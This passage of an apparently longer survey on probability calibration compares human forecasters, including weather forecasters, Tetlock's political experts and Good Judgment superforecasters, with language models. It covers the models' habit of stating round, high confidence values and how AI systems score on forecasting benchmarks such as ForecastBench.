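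Rounding sometimes helped near the ends of the scale. For the forecasters as a whole, moving forecasts below 14% or above 86% to the middle of their seventh of the scale, about 7% or 93%, improved the median question's Brier score by 0.5% and its logarithmic score by 7.5%. Many of these forecasts must have been too extreme, so moving a 100% to 93% corrected some overconfidence. The same rounding worsened the Brier score of superforecasters' extreme forecasts by 32% on the median question. Rounding inwards therefore helps people who are too sure but can harm forecasters whose extreme forecasts are well judged. Rounding outwards to 0% or 100% risks a very large penalty.

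Friedman and colleagues also estimated how many levels of probability each person could use reliably. They divided the probability scale into equal parts and found the smallest number of parts at which rounding no longer made that person's forecasts measurably worse. The average for superforecasters was 11.3, close to the eleven values that Adams allowed in 1957. In the simplest version of their analysis, an average man outside that group could use between three and four. The estimates are cautious, because a small loss is hard to detect in one person's record, and people who had made more forecasts tended to get higher figures. They still give some support to the 1976 view that people draw finer distinctions than they can justify.

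An hour of training in probability raised the number by about 0.7, and working in a team by about 0.4. Education, numeracy and thinking style made no measurable difference among people of similar forecasting skill, but more than half of the forecasters had completed postgraduate training, so they varied less than the general population. How often a person avoided multiples of 10 didn't matter either, so a forecast of 63% is weak evidence that the forecaster can tell 63% from 60%.

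## Round numbers in models' stated confidence

When a prompt allows any whole number from 0 to 100, language models give multiples of 5 about as often as the older Americans in the surveys did. But people use round numbers from the whole scale, while models answering ordinary test questions mostly use those between 90 and 100.

### A few numbers near the top

Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, gave six models 1,000 questions from the multiple-choice test MMLU, 1,319 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, and 817 questions about common misconceptions. Each prompt asked for an answer and a confidence rating, given as a whole number from 0 (no confidence) to 100 (certainty).

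| Model | Most common value | Answers with that value | Share of those right | Answers with one of the top three values | Multiples of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42% | 85% | 85% | 94% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 | 36% | 79% | 78% | 89% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 | 39% | 76% | 82% | 90% |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51% | 83% | 89% | 92% |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 56% | 71% | 90% | 95% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68% | 79% | 92% | 97% |

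If the models had chosen evenly among the 101 whole numbers from 0 to 100, 21% of their answers would have been multiples of 5. No model used more than 28 of those numbers.

The bunching worsens the Brier score more than the rounding does. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 100% confidence for about two thirds of its answers and got 79% of those right. The 21-point gap adds 0.21², or 0.044, to the Brier score on those answers, about 70 times the most that rounding to the nearest 5% can add.

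The accuracy figures may be too low. GPT-5.2 got only 78% of the GSM8K problems right in this study, but Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) reported 93.6% for the much older GPT-4 in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* Dai and Wang's grading may have missed some right answers, in which case the models were less overconfident than the table suggests. The grading doesn't affect the counts of which numbers the models wrote.

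The older Americans' answers were much more spread out, but the surveys asked about the future, where we would expect fewer high numbers than on a quiz. The quiz questions used by Sun, Li and colleagues make a fairer comparison. People often said 50% on these questions too, while GPT-4o rarely went that low. GPT-4o was no more accurate than people were, so greater knowledge can't explain its higher numbers.

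### Changing the scale

Dai and Wang then changed the ends of the scale and kept the rest of the prompt the same. On a scale from 3 to 38, for instance, a model that is 95% sure should write 36, and a model that is certain should write 38.

| Scale | Whole numbers that are multiples of 5 | Answers that were multiples of 5 | Answers clearly outside the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–100 | 21% | 89–97% | 0–0.1% |
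| 0–97 | 20% | 85–94% | 0.4–1.2% |
| 0–73 | 20% | 71–83% | 2–6% |
| 3–38 | 19% | 58–68% | 9–21% |

Even on the 3–38 scale, the models chose multiples of 5 at least three times as often as they would have by choosing evenly across the scale. The round endpoints of the usual scale therefore don't fully explain the preference for round numbers.

But most of the models' answers on the 3–38 scale were within the range, so the models weren't simply writing 95 whatever the prompt asked for. In another test, Dai and Wang reversed the labels for GPT-5.2, so that 0 meant certainty and 100 meant no confidence. Its confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones almost as well as before, which couldn't have happened if it had kept giving its surest answers the highest numbers.

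The models adjusted less well to a scale from 60 to 100, where 60 meant no confidence. On the standard scale, the middle 90% of GPT-5.2's answers covered about 12 points. The new scale is 40 points wide, so correct rescaling would have narrowed that range to about 5 points. GPT-5.2's answers covered 3 points, and Qwen3-30B's covered only about 1. Both models' answers clustered closer to the top of the scale, and expected calibration error rose from 0.08 to 0.16 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.17 to 0.24 for Qwen3-30B.

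Compared with the standard scale, a scale from 0 to 20 reduced expected calibration error by 0.02 to 0.04 in all six models and improved discrimination, while accuracy barely changed. In the two models for which Dai and Wang report it, the share of multiples of 5 fell to about 60%. On this scale, 18 and 19 stand for 90% and 95%, so a model has to write numbers that aren't round to express its usual levels of confidence.

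The gain in discrimination may be partly an artefact of the measure. Dai and Wang count confidence as high if it is above a fixed cut-off, either 0.9 or 0.95. GPT-5.2's most common value, 95, is high under the first cut-off but not the second, so the score depends partly on where a scale's most common values fall. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) provides other support for the broader point. It compared several ways of asking, including a number from 0 to 100 and five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and concluded that stated confidence is not a stable property of a model.

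### Rounding when confidence is not high

Models still round their confidence when it isn't near the top of the scale. LifeEval, the test about age at death, can show this because the right probability is often far below 90%. Michael and colleagues found that 91.4% of the chat models' stated probabilities on the test were multiples of 5%, compared with 61.1% for the reasoning models. Claude Sonnet 4 rounded 98.8% of the time, although its average confidence was only 50%. Rounding and bunching near 100% are therefore separate tendencies.

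The average for reasoning models hides large differences, both between models and between question sets.

| Multiples of 5% | LifeEval | Science trivia | Logic puzzles | Reading passages | True-or-false trivia | Judging given answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18% | 30% | 37% | 63% | 74% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29% | 66% | 97% | 95% | 68% | 99% |
| GPT-o3 | 70% | 77% | 72% | 84% | 50% | 55% |
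| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 90% | 73% | 95% | 97% | 46% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99% | 100% | 94% | 100% | 96% | 100% |

The low figures on LifeEval come mainly from models that often used actuarial life tables. A model that adds up chances of death from a table will get a result like 37%, and there is no reason to round it to 35%. When Michael and colleagues kept only the answers that showed no sign of using the tables, the rounded share rose from 18% to 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 29% to 44% for DeepSeek-R1, though few answers remained.

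The last column fits this pattern. It covers the only question set where the prompt asked for only a probability, with no written reasoning, and 10 of the 11 models rounded at least 98% of the time. Models may write a round number by default and a finer one when they have worked something out. Reasoning alone doesn't seem to be enough to produce finer numbers. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Qwen3-32B and Claude Sonnet 3.7 used only a few confidence values whether or not they reasoned first.

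In models, as in people, rounding and poor calibration are separate faults. Claude Sonnet 3.7 rounded 90.1% of its LifeEval probabilities but had an expected calibration error of only 0.040. Gemini 2.5 Flash rounded about half as often (48.9%) but had a higher error, 0.098.

### Where the round numbers come from

Rounding begins when the model writes its confidence down. Michael and colleagues found that fewer than 1% of the token probabilities that GPT-4o and two Llama models gave to their answers were multiples of 5%. This is expected, since a computed probability can take any value, such as 0.8734. Random error is a poor explanation for the rounding, because when Dai and Wang made GPT-5.2's output more random, the share of multiples of 5 fell slightly, from 94% to 88%.

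Xiong and colleagues tested five models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and found that the models' stated confidence was mostly between 80% and 100% and usually a multiple of 5. They thought this resembled how people talk about confidence and suggested that the models might be imitating people, but they did not test this.

Xiong and colleagues based the human side of the comparison on *Navigating the Grey Area*, in which Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023) counted percentages in a sample of the Pile, a large collection of training text. The counts peaked at multiples of 5 and 10, most sharply at 50, 95 and 100. Many of these percentages don't express how sure the writer is, as in "100% organic" and "95% confidence interval". Zhou and colleagues also read 100 uses of "100%" in posts from question-and-answer websites. The writers negated 44 of these, as in "I'm not 100% sure", and only three expressed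 complete certainty. A model that copied these writers would rarely give 100% as its confidence, yet 100 was the most common value for two of Dai and Wang's six models.

The shortage of 50s is also evidence against the idea that models imitate people, at least the people in surveys and experiments. But those people had to answer every question. People writing online choose when to mention a number, and someone who is 50% sure of an answer may not bother to post it, so a model that imitates their writing could give mostly high numbers. On a set of film reviews, Qwen3-32B used only eight confidence values, and the only one that wasn't a multiple of 5 was 98. This looks human, because people also give their most precise answers near the ends of the scale.

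Another possibility is that models prefer numbers that are common in text generally, whatever those numbers refer to. This can't be a matter of single digits. Shao, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Benford's Curse*, found that digits in a large training corpus roughly follow Benford's law, under which the chance that a number starts with the digit *d* is

P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

Under Benford's law, about 30% of numbers should start with 1 and fewer than 5% with 9. The open models tested on arithmetic problems wrote too many small digits, even though the right answers contained every digit equally often. A preference for small digits would make a model write 10 or 20 more often than 90 or 95.

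Whole numbers are a better candidate, but the evidence is weak. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, compared how often percentages appeared in several kinds of text with how often commercial models used them to state confidence. The rank correlations were positive but ranged from only 0.06 to 0.47. The frequencies of the percentages also varied with the kind of text, with 100 especially common in news articles and 50 in books and Reddit comments. Ulmer and colleagues couldn't tell whether the models had trained on these texts.

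Dai and Wang favour the number-frequency explanation and cite token probabilities from Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B as evidence. Just before these models wrote their confidence, multiples of 5 had 92% and 94% of the probability. On the 0–20 scale, the figures fell to 67% and 70%. But a model chooses the number it writes from these probabilities, so they would be high for round numbers whatever the cause. They therefore don't show where the preference came from, and Dai and Wang did not count numbers in any training text.

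A third explanation is that models have learned a standard reply to questions about their confidence, perhaps from the example replies used in post-training. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), small instruction-tuned models stated near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they were right or wrong. A default of answering near the top of the scale would also explain why answers clustered towards 100 on the 60–100 scale, and why most of them stayed in range when the maximum was 38. Such a default could survive reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers, because the stated confidence would not affect the reward.

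The default can't fully explain stated confidence, because stated confidence varies with the answer. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that a model's internal activity just after its answer predicts some of the variation in its stated confidence that token probabilities don't predict. The model therefore seems to use some information about the answer when it picks a number, even if it picks from a short list.

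A training experiment could separate the three explanations. Starting from an open base model such as Olmo 3, a researcher would train three copies:

- One would learn from text in which people's statements of confidence use different numbers, such as "I'm 85% sure" in place of "I'm 90% sure".
- Another would learn from text with the same change to prices, discounts and statistics, but not to statements of confidence.
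- The last would learn from unchanged text, with the new numbers only in the example replies used in post-training.

If only the first copy came to prefer 85, that would support imitation as the explanation. The same change in the second copy would support number frequency, and in the third it would show that post-training can create the default. Comparing the released versions of Olmo 3 would be much cheaper, but it couldn't distinguish imitation from number frequency, because base models learn from human statements of confidence and from other numbers at the same time.

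Shao and colleagues also identified a small set of components inside the models that favoured particular digits. Removing some of them partly corrected the excess of small digits. The same method could show which components produce the 95s, and whether removing those components makes stated confidence more informative. It would not show what in the model's training led to the 95s.

### The practical cost

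People often use a model's confidence to decide which answers to accept and which to check. When the model states only a few different values, they have few cut-offs to choose from. Someone who accepted only the answers Gemini 3.1 Pro rated at 100 in Dai and Wang's tests would still have found about one in five of them wrong, and could not have set the cut-off any higher. Xiong and colleagues found an even more extreme case with GPT-4, which stated 100% for every GSM8K problem when it reasoned step by step. Its expected calibration error was only 0.064 because it got 93.6% of the problems right, but its confidence was useless for finding the mistakes.

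*Evaluation Pitfalls* measured the effect of round-number confidence values when Qwen3-32B classified film reviews as positive or negative. More than half of the model's confidence values were exactly 95. Rejecting the least confident 23.6% of its answers left the rest 97.9% accurate. Reaching 98% required moving to the next available cut-off, which rejected 39.7% of the answers.

Calibration is also harder to measure when a model states only a few values. Expected calibration error depends on how the researcher groups the answers, and a small change in the groups can move a large block of answers. Suppose a model states 90% for 100 answers and gets 96 right, and states 95% for another 100 and gets 85 right. If the two blocks are in separate groups, the errors are 0.06 and 0.10, for an average of 0.08. If they are in the same group, mean confidence is 92.5%, accuracy is 90.5%, and the error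 is 0.02, because the underconfidence and overconfidence mostly cancel. When Dai and Wang went from 10 groups to 20, GPT-5.2's error on MMLU rose from 0.082 to 0.102 with no change in its answers. On the 0–20 scale, it rose only from 0.051 to 0.058.

The way results are plotted can also change which method looks best. Some studies plot accuracy against the share of answers rejected and join the points with straight lines, which gives a method credit for cut-offs that no user could choose. *Evaluation Pitfalls* compared five ways of getting confidence from Qwen3-32B. Asking the model four times and counting how often it gave the same answer ranked first with straight lines but last with steps, which credit only the cut-offs that exist.

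The paper also describes a way to get finer numbers without asking the model again. It replaces each digit of the stated confidence with an average of the possible digits, weighted by their token probabilities:

confidence = 10 × (average tens digit) + (average units digit)

If the tens digit is 9 with probability 0.8 and 8 with probability 0.2, its average is 8.8. If the units digit is 5 with probability 0.7 and 0 with probability 0.3, its average is 3.5. The confidence is then 88 + 3.5 = 91.5%, even if the model wrote 95%. (This treats the two digits as independent, which is only approximately true.)

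On the film reviews, the method increased the number of distinct confidence values from eight to 630, which gave users more places to set a cut-off. A user who wanted 98% accuracy had to reject only 28.1% of the answers. Over four classification tasks, however, AUROC rose only from 0.661 to 0.670, and the model remained poorly calibrated, with expected calibration error falling only from 0.235 to 0.234. The method also needs token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide.

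## Experts, political forecasters and the effect of feedback

Most participants in the experiments described so far answered quiz questions in an unfamiliar format, and many never learned how they had done. Some professionals judge probabilities every working day and soon find out whether they were right. Several of these groups are well calibrated, and feedback is a popular explanation. The evidence from political forecasting only partly supports this explanation.

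### Weather forecasters and bridge players

The US National Weather Service has attached probabilities to its rain forecasts since 1965, and its forecasters soon became very good at it. Lichtenstein and colleagues describe results from sites around the country between April 1967 and March 1968. For the period immediately after each forecast, the stated probabilities differed from the actual frequency of rain by an average of 3 percentage points. Two periods later, the difference was 5 points, and forecasters gave high probabilities less often.

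Some earlier forecasters had done worse. In 4,138 rain forecasts from a 1962 study, the low probabilities were too low and the high ones too high. Allan Murphy credited the improvement to years of practice with probabilities, and to the later figures coming from real forecasts on the job. (Cooke's forecasts of 1906 show good discrimination, but nobody can check their calibration, because he never said how often a "doubtful" forecast should come true.)

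Experience with a subject may help even if the forecaster has never had to give probabilities for it. In the early 1970s the Weather Service published no probabilities with its temperature forecasts, yet the two Denver forecasters who gave Murphy and Winkler 50% and 75% temperature ranges were close to calibrated. Two of their colleagues instead gave the probability that the temperature would fall within a range of fixed width around their best guess, and their probabilities were consistently too high. This is surprising because most people do better when they judge a range than when they produce one, but with two forecasters per method, the result may reflect only differences between individuals.

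In bridge, two partners bid for a contract to win at least a certain number of tricks, and they find out within minutes whether they succeeded. Keren (1987) found that expert players were well calibrated about their chances of making a contract. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, also describe racetrack bettors as well calibrated, and point out that all these people received clear feedback many times.

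A simple calculation shows why the number of occasions matters. Suppose a forecaster's 80% forecasts come true only 70% of the time. After *n* such forecasts, the standard error of the observed share is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / n)

With 84 forecasts, the 10-point gap is twice the standard error. Someone who says 80% twice a week will have that much evidence in about ten months. An expert who makes five-year political forecasts will have no such evidence for five years, and may have forgotten the forecasts by then.

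The cases also need to resemble one another. In a hearing experiment Clarke reported in 1960, listeners picked out words through noise and rated their confidence. After 12 practice tests of 75 items each, which they scored themselves, their calibration was good on average, but they still showed the hard-easy effect, with overconfidence about words that were hard to make out and underconfidence about clear ones. When Clarke increased the number of possible words from 4 to 16, the listeners became overconfident in heavy noise.

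Even frequent feedback on a familiar task doesn't guarantee calibration. In *Unskilled and optimistic* (2013), competitive bridge players predicted their results before each session and learned them afterwards. They were overconfident, although they knew how skilled they were compared with others and remembered their past performance without bias. Perhaps players' predictions about a whole session partly reflect hope, unlike their judgments about a single contract.

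### When feedback is slow

Medical researchers who lead clinical trials may wait years for a result and see only a few in a career. *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* compares their forecasts with what happened.

| Outcome | Average forecast | How often it happened | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trial achieves its main scientific aim | 59.6% | 43.3% | 0.25 |
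| It recruits enough patients | 78.8% | 42.7% | 0.38 |
| It closes on time | 72.2% | 13.4% | 0.52 |

Forecasting 50% every time would score 0.25, so the investigators did no better than that on the scientific aim and much worse on the other two. Their forecasts for the scientific aim still tended to be higher when it was met, with an AUROC of 0.77.

Slow feedback is probably only part of the explanation. The investigators were forecasting the success of their own projects, and a researcher who expected a trial to fail would have been less likely to start it. The group therefore contains too many optimists. The same selection effect puts too many overrated conjectures on a list of those a model predicts it will prove.

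More information can make people more overconfident if nobody checks their judgments. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) cites a 1965 study by Oskamp in which psychologists became more confident in their diagnoses as they read more about patients' lives, without a matching gain in accuracy.

### Tetlock's political experts

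Philip Tetlock reported the largest study of experts with poor feedback in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. According to *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019), he collected 82,361 probability estimates over 20 years from 284 experts, who averaged more than 12 years of experience in their fields.

Collins, in *Expert Political judgment*, describes the usual form of the questions. An expert saw three possible outcomes and divided 10 points among them according to how likely each was. For example, economic growth might be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. (The Long Now Foundation (2007) gives a figure of 28,000 forecasts, presumably because it counts each set of three estimates once.)

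Events that the experts called impossible or nearly impossible happened about 15% of the time, and events they called a sure thing failed to happen more than a quarter of the time. The laboratory volunteers did slightly better, since they were wrong about 20% of the time when they were certain.

Tetlock compared the experts with several mechanical rules. The simplest, which reviewers call the chimpanzee, gave the three outcomes equal chances. Another assumed that recent trends would continue. LeCompte reports in *Expert Political Judgment* that the experts barely beat the chimpanzee. Collins reports in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment* that both simple algorithms and more complex models beat the experts. He adds that non-experts did worse than the experts, so the experts' knowledge did help. But specialists forecasting in their own field were no more accurate than experts from other fields.

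The experts' style of thinking mattered more than their qualifications, their politics or their access to classified information. Tetlock divided them into hedgehogs, who explained most events with one big idea, and foxes, who drew on many ideas and criticised their own. Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* notes that the hedgehogs were far more likely to call something certain or impossible. The foxes did better than the chimpanzee and sometimes beat the trend rule, though not by much.

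Moore and colleagues report that the experts were overconfident by 12 percentage points on average. Their overconfidence was over 20 points for long-term forecasts in their own field, but only about 3 points for short-term forecasts in other fields. Familiarity with a subject seems to have made these experts more confident without making them much more accurate. The time span may matter as much as the expertise, because long-term forecasts are harder and feedback on them is slower. The two figures differ in both time span and expertise, so we can't tell from them how much each contributed.

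### Were the experts wrong, or only early?

Experts who had made bad forecasts often refused to accept that they were wrong. Some argued that the event had almost happened, others that it would still happen. Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, take these defences seriously. If two navies are confronting each other and no one has died by the deadline, a forecaster who gave a high probability of a fatal clash may have understood the danger better than one who gave a low probability.

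In the book, Tetlock rescored the forecasts to allow for such objections. He adjusted for how hard the questions were, for disagreements about what had really happened, and for experts who thought one kind of mistake was worse than the other. He also gave partial credit when an expert could argue that a forecast had been nearly right or just early. Suppose an expert gave 90% to an event that didn't happen. The usual squared error is 0.9², or 0.81. If the scorer counts the near miss as 0.3 of an occurrence, the error falls to (0.9 − 0.3)², or 0.36.

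These adjustments helped the hedgehogs most, because they had made the most bold errors, but the foxes still scored better. Partial credit is also one-sided if only failed forecasts receive it. Few experts volunteer that they were almost wrong, but one who was right by luck should lose some credit for the same reason.

Mellers and colleagues describe a case in which good forecasters were unlucky. In September 2011, forecasters had to estimate the chance that a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would turn deadly by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at about 20%, roughly the historical rate, and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on Brier's original scale, where 2 is the worst possible, while untrained people working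 alone scored 1.31. Those scores correspond to steady forecasts of about 15% and 19%. The better-informed groups did worse, although their reasoning may have been sound.

### The Good Judgment Project

Tetlock and Barbara Mellers later helped run the Good Judgment Project, which won a forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. The forecasts in the earlier study of rounding came from this tournament. Its rules gave forecasters much of what Tetlock's experts had lacked. Participants had to give every possible outcome a probability, could update their forecasts whenever they liked, and saw their Brier scores on a leaderboard.

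Moore and colleagues analysed 494,552 forecasts that 2,860 people made on 344 questions over three years, leaving out the superforecasters. On average, people were 65.4% confident in the outcome they thought most likely, and that outcome happened 63.3% of the time. The project had randomly assigned people to work alone or in online teams, and to receive about an hour of training or none.

| | Mean confidence | Share right | Overconfidence (points) |
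|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 |
| Alone, trained | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 |
| In a team, untrained | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 |
| In a team, trained | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 |

Training mainly lowered forecasters' confidence, while working in teams mainly raised their accuracy. The training taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, to average several estimates, and to beware of both overconfidence and excessive caution. Its effect lasted throughout the forecasting year. Most of the early training experiments had less success, though people here also kept receiving scores on real forecasts. Members of the online teams shared news articles and criticised one another's reasoning. They never had to agree on a single forecast, and since most had no other relationship with one another, they had little reason to avoid disagreement.

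An overconfidence of 2 points is low for questions this hard. When laboratory groups got about 65% of their answers right, they were overconfident by 10 points on selected questions and 5 on randomly sampled ones. The comparison is rough, because some tournament questions had up to five possible outcomes. Forecasters could also skip questions, and the average forecaster answered only 65 of them, so many probably avoided subjects they knew little about.

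The forecasters' main weakness was overconfidence in their forecasts of 100%. These made up 7.8% of all their forecasts, and only 84% of them came true, compared with 90% of forecasts made at 95%. Mellers and colleagues trace the problem to forecasts that people made early and didn't revise. In their two years of data, forecasts of 100% were right about 70% of the time when made in the first fifth of the period a question was open, and about 90% of the time when made in the last fifth.

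Feedback explains less of the forecasters' good calibration than one might expect. Moore and colleagues found that calibration was good from the start, and that people with three years of experience were not significantly better calibrated than those with one. If people had become calibrated by learning from their scores, the more experienced group should have done better. People may have been careful even before receiving any scores because they knew the scores would be public. The participants were also unusual, since nearly two thirds had a master's degree or a doctorate and many spent several hours a week on their forecasts. Even the untrained people working alone were less than half as overconfident as the average in the laboratory studies that Moore and colleagues use for comparison.

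Students who forecast the results of President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and Russia were close to calibrated without practice or scores, which is another problem for the feedback explanation. One possible reason is that they judged events the researchers had listed, so they had no answer of their own to defend.

### Superforecasters and crowds

After the first year, the project put its 60 best performers, the top 2%, into five elite teams. Mellers (2015), in *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions*, reports that their results didn't fall back towards the average in either of the next two years, as they should have if these forecasters had merely been lucky.

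On questions that stayed open for at least a month, the superforecasters' average Brier score in the first week was 0.25 on the doubled scale. Untrained people working alone scored 0.26 in the last week, when they had much more information. The superforecasters were better calibrated than the other groups, but much of their advantage came from resolution, their ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones.

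Talent can't explain all of this advantage, because the project changed several things at once. The superforecasters worked with other excellent forecasters and updated far more often, making 7.8 predictions per question compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) found that cognitive ability, political knowledge and open-mindedness all predicted accuracy among 743 of the project's forecasters. The result for open-mindedness fits Tetlock's earlier finding about foxes.

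The project's published successes also include forecasts that no single person made. Its best algorithm averaged many people's probabilities, giving some people more weight, and then pushed the result towards 0% or 100%. The push can help because an average can be underconfident even when the individuals aren't. Suppose an event starts at even odds, and two forecasters with separate evidence each arrive at 70%. Each has evidence worth odds of 7 to 3, so the two together justify odds of 49 to 9, or 84%, but their average is still 70%. A language model that matches a crowd forecast therefore may not match the calibration of any person in the crowd.

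### Intelligence analysts who were too cautious

Some professional forecasters are underconfident. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) assessed 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports. The analysts worked in the Intelligence Assessment Secretariat, which informs government leaders about regions including the Middle East and Africa (Yirka, 2014, *Researchers measure accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*). The forecasts' calibration and discrimination were both very good, and senior analysts discriminated better than junior ones.

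The remaining errors were mostly underconfidence. In their own account for the magazine Policy Options, Mandel and Barnes call this unsurprising, since people who are right most of the time have little room to be overconfident. But the analysts were more underconfident about the harder forecasts, the reverse of the usual hard-easy effect.

Tetlock and Mellers doubted that these forecasts were comparable with those in the 2005 book. Ninety-six percent of the Canadian forecasts covered less than a year, while many of the earlier ones covered five years or more. Over half of the Canadian forecasts had perfect or nearly perfect Brier scores (0 or 0.01), which suggests that many of the questions were easy. Experts rated the questions' difficulty only after the outcomes were known, when surprising events can look obvious.

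*Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* addresses part of this criticism with a larger set of 3,622 forecasts, of which 2,013 used words that the researchers could translate into probabilities. The analysts were again well calibrated but underconfident, and the results did not support the idea that easy topics explained their success. Some of the underconfidence could come from the translation. If an analyst writes "likely" to mean 85% but the researchers read it as 75%, the analyst will look too cautious.

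Accountability is another plausible cause. Tetlock's experts were anonymous, while intelligence analysts must answer to superiors and politicians. Mandel and Barnes found more underconfidence in forecasts that mattered more to policy, where a mistake would presumably do an analyst more harm. The agencies' training may add to the effect. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* argues that agencies warn analysts about overconfidence without first checking whether the analysts are overconfident. Such warnings may simply make every forecast more cautious, leaving decision makers with less information.

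The effect of accountability probably depends on what people are held accountable for. An analyst who is punished for any confident forecast that turns out wrong is safest staying near the middle of the scale, which produces underconfidence. If missing a disaster is worse than raising a false alarm, it is safest to overstate the chance of disaster, as some weather forecasters did with rain. Forecasters who care only about their average Brier score do best by giving the probability they actually believe. The tournament was close to this last case, while intelligence work, where nobody normally keeps such scores, is closer to the first two.

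Mandel and Barnes suggest that researchers can correct consistent underconfidence afterwards by moving the stated probabilities closer to 0% or 100%, for example by reading 75% as 85%. This works only while the analysts' habits stay the same.

### Which people, on which task

"Human overconfidence" is therefore a poor fixed standard for language models. A model that was overconfident by 5 points would be less overconfident than Tetlock's experts but more overconfident than the Good Judgment Project's trained teams, so the choice of group could reverse the conclusion.

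Comparing models with "experts" doesn't solve the problem either. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast* suggests that practised amateurs on the forecasting site Metaculus outperformed specialists in infectious disease modelling on several questions about COVID-19. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes*, Tetlock says that researchers also still disagree about how far good calibration carries over from one subject to another. He gives the example of someone who has learned to be well calibrated about poker hands.

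Feedback seems to help, but some people are well calibrated without it, and it doesn't always prevent overconfidence. The groups that did best also tended to predict over short time spans, answer familiar kinds of question and have a reason to care about their scores. No study has varied all of these factors separately. Tetlock and Mellers concede that Tetlock's book did not prove that analysts are incurably miscalibrated, and that neither the Canadian study nor their own tournament proved that analysts are typically well calibrated. A fair comparison would give a model and a specified group of people the same questions on the same dates, with the same response scale and access to news and past results.

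## Language models as forecasters of real events

Forecasting tournaments come close to such a comparison, because people and models can answer the same questions before anyone knows the outcomes. A model can't have memorized an answer that didn't exist when its training ended. Question writers also can't choose questions for their surprising answers, a practice that helped make people look overconfident on general-knowledge tests.

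Early language models were poor forecasters. According to *Foresight Arena* (2026), GPT-4 did not do significantly better in a live 2023 tournament than forecasting 50% on every question would have. In 2024, Halawi and colleagues built a system that searched the news and came close to the accuracy of human crowds, and Schoenegger and colleagues found that the combined forecasts of 12 models rivalled those of a human crowd on 31 questions. AI systems now compete with the best human forecasters, but researchers have published much more about their total scores than about their calibration.

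### How answers leak into a test

Waiting for events takes time, so many researchers run backtests, in which they ask a model for the forecast it would have made before something that has already happened. The outcome can leak into the forecast if the model's training data covers the event, or if its search tool returns an article written after the supposed forecasting date. Telling a model to pretend it doesn't know the outcome works poorly, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses by the forecasting site Metaculus.

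*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which several copies of a model search the news independently and a supervising model resolves their disagreements. In a backtest, the system's Brier score was 0.108, compared with 0.111 for superforecasters. Leaked information affected about 1.65% of its search results despite the researchers' efforts to prevent leaks.

Researchers can also treat human and model forecasts unequally in a backtest. The Metaculus review describes one in which a system scored 0.0934 on 177 questions, slightly better than a human crowd's 0.0952 (lower is better). But the researchers had recalibrated the system's forecasts and not the crowd's. Before recalibration, the system scored 0.0999, which was worse than the crowd. The result also did not replicate on other questions.

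### ForecastBench

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, avoids leaks by asking only about the future. Half of its questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and half are about figures in public databases, such as share prices. *Foresight Arena* reports the scores in the first row below, and the second row comes from the Metaculus review. The last two rows come from Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* and *The Copier Line*, an analysis by the pseudonymous Dominus (2026). The August figures are converted from ForecastBench's 100-point index.

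| Date | Questions | Superforecasters | Best AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | All | 0.096 | 0.122 |
| October 2025 | All, adjusted for difficulty | 0.081 | 0.101 |
| April 2026 | Market questions, adjusted | 0.039 | 0.059 |
| August 2026 | Market questions, adjusted | 0.060 | 0.055 |

In 2024 the general public scored 0.121, about the same as the best models. By October 2025 the median member of the public had fallen to 22nd place.

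Scores are comparable only within a row. Thirty-nine superforecasters made all of the group's forecasts on a single day in July 2024. Their score is still much worse in August 2026 than in April 2026 because the later market questions were harder, and ForecastBench adds the average difficulty of its market questions to everyone's adjusted score.

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best came from the company Cassi AI, and others came from xAI and Google DeepMind. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasts, objected in *Not So Fast*. According to Dominus, it complained that continually improving systems were competing with human forecasts from two years earlier. The institute acknowledged that this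 comparison becomes less reliable over time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

Market prices are a further complication. ForecastBench shows forecasters the price on each market question, which is itself a good forecast. Its index is

index = 100 × (1 − √adjusted Brier score)

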